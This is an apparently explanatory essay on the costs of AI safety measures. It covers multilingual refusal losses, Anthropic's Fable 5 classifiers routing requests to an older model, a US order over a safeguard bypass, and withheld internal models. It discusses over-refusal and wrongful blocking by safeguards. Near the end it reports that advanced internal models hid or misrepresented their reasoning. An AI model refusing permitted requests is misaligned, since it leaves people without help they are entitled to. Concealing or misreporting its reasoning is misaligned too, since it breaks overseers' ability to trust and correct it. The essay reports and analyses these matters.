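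Safety training usually had greater drawbacks for speakers of other languages than for English speakers. In many cases, it also reduced harmful answers less in their language than in English. In Chinese, it reduced them about as much as in English but still had greater drawbacks with most of the models. Qwen3's safety training seemed to have only small drawbacks in some languages, but only because it hardly worked in them.

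Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. Counting only refusals would miss the loss on the other two sets, where the safer version refused about as often as the other one but gave answers that were less useful, mainly because they were less practical and covered less.

The study's estimate of the safety cost relies on an AI judge and machine-translated questions, and removing the refusal direction may affect more than refusals, though the study includes checks on these points. It also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether the gap is closing. Developers could probably narrow the gap with more careful training in each language, but they have less commercial reason to do so for Thai than for English. The users most affected may therefore have the least influence over whether that happens.

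### What Fable 5's users give up

The 1% system covered a narrow set of subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, came with classifiers that covered much more, including cybersecurity and nearly all of biology and chemistry. When the classifiers detect a request on one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

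That is hard to compare with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier system refused. If every session has 20 requests, 5% of sessions are affected, and the older model answers only one request in each of those, it answers 0.25% of all requests. But in Anthropic's apps, the older model keeps answering after a switch unless the user changes it back. If the switch comes halfway through a session, the older model answers 2.5% of all requests. Either way, the safeguards affect far more requests than before, though an answer from a slightly weaker model is much better than a refusal.

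The safeguards are a small burden for most people, but they remove nearly all the benefit of the new model for a few professions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, scores far higher. In the autumn, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development. A file or web page that the model reads can also trigger a switch to another model, even if the user's question is harmless. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests it blocks, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

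Anthropic released Fable 5 quickly with safeguards that it admitted were too broad, accepting more wrongful blocks rather than delaying the release to narrow the classifiers. Chromium's developers faced a similar choice about which part of the safety tax to accept.

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, to selected organisations while it worked on safeguards. Everyone else waited about two months for Fable 5. Safety work probably caused only part of that delay, because Anthropic was also finishing a newer and cheaper model. Mythos 5 went only to approved users, at first mainly those defending important software. Businesses that use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which it says will help it detect attacks.

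It is unclear whether these costs are falling. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August and says it is working to make the safeguards more precise, but it doesn't seem to have published a new figure for how often they trigger. It has also added a category covering some requests about building advanced AI systems, which the model now hands over. As models become more capable, more subjects may need a safeguard, so the total cost could rise even if each classifier improves.

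### An order that Anthropic disputed

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials were concerned about a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and disputed that it justified recalling models that customers were already using, according to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company said it had to switch off both models for everybody in order to comply.

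*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back on 1 July. Fable 5 came with a new classifier that blocked the disputed method in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) notes that the classifier might also block harmless requests more often.

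This is the clearest case so far of a government making an AI developer bear a safety cost that it had argued against. Every customer, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover, lost access to both models for 19 days, and the safeguards may have wrongly blocked more requests afterwards. The order may have led Anthropic to add the new classifier sooner, but the company was already updating its safeguards and might have added one anyway.

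The case is weak evidence of how an ordinary regulation would work. An export order takes effect immediately and applies to one company, so it leaves no time to find a cheaper way to comply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, gave software makers three years. Nobody seems to have reported a case in which the EU's AI Act forced a developer to pay for a safeguard it had refused.

### Models that stay inside the company

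The largest cost may be that of holding back models, which nobody has measured. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

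Most of this comes from anonymous sources, but the companies confirmed part of it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Delaying a model's release can cost a company more than running a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $2 billion a month, spends $500 million a month running its models, and would earn 20% more with a new model. Each month of delay costs it $400 million in sales. A safeguard that makes the models 1% more expensive to run adds $5 million a month, so one month of delay costs as much as running the safeguard for more than six years.

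Anthropic's engineers got classifiers to run with little compute by finding better ways to do a check they already knew how to do. That kind of progress won't shorten a delay if nobody knows which check would show that a model is safe. The people Mills interviewed said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it, so the delay could grow with each generation.

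No law seems to have required either company to hold these models back. Google also adopted Rust voluntarily, but it had found that Rust saved its programmers work. A company that withholds a model loses sales and may lose customers to a rival that releases one. It can still use the model for its own research, but outsiders lose the benefits they would have had from a release and have no say in the decision.
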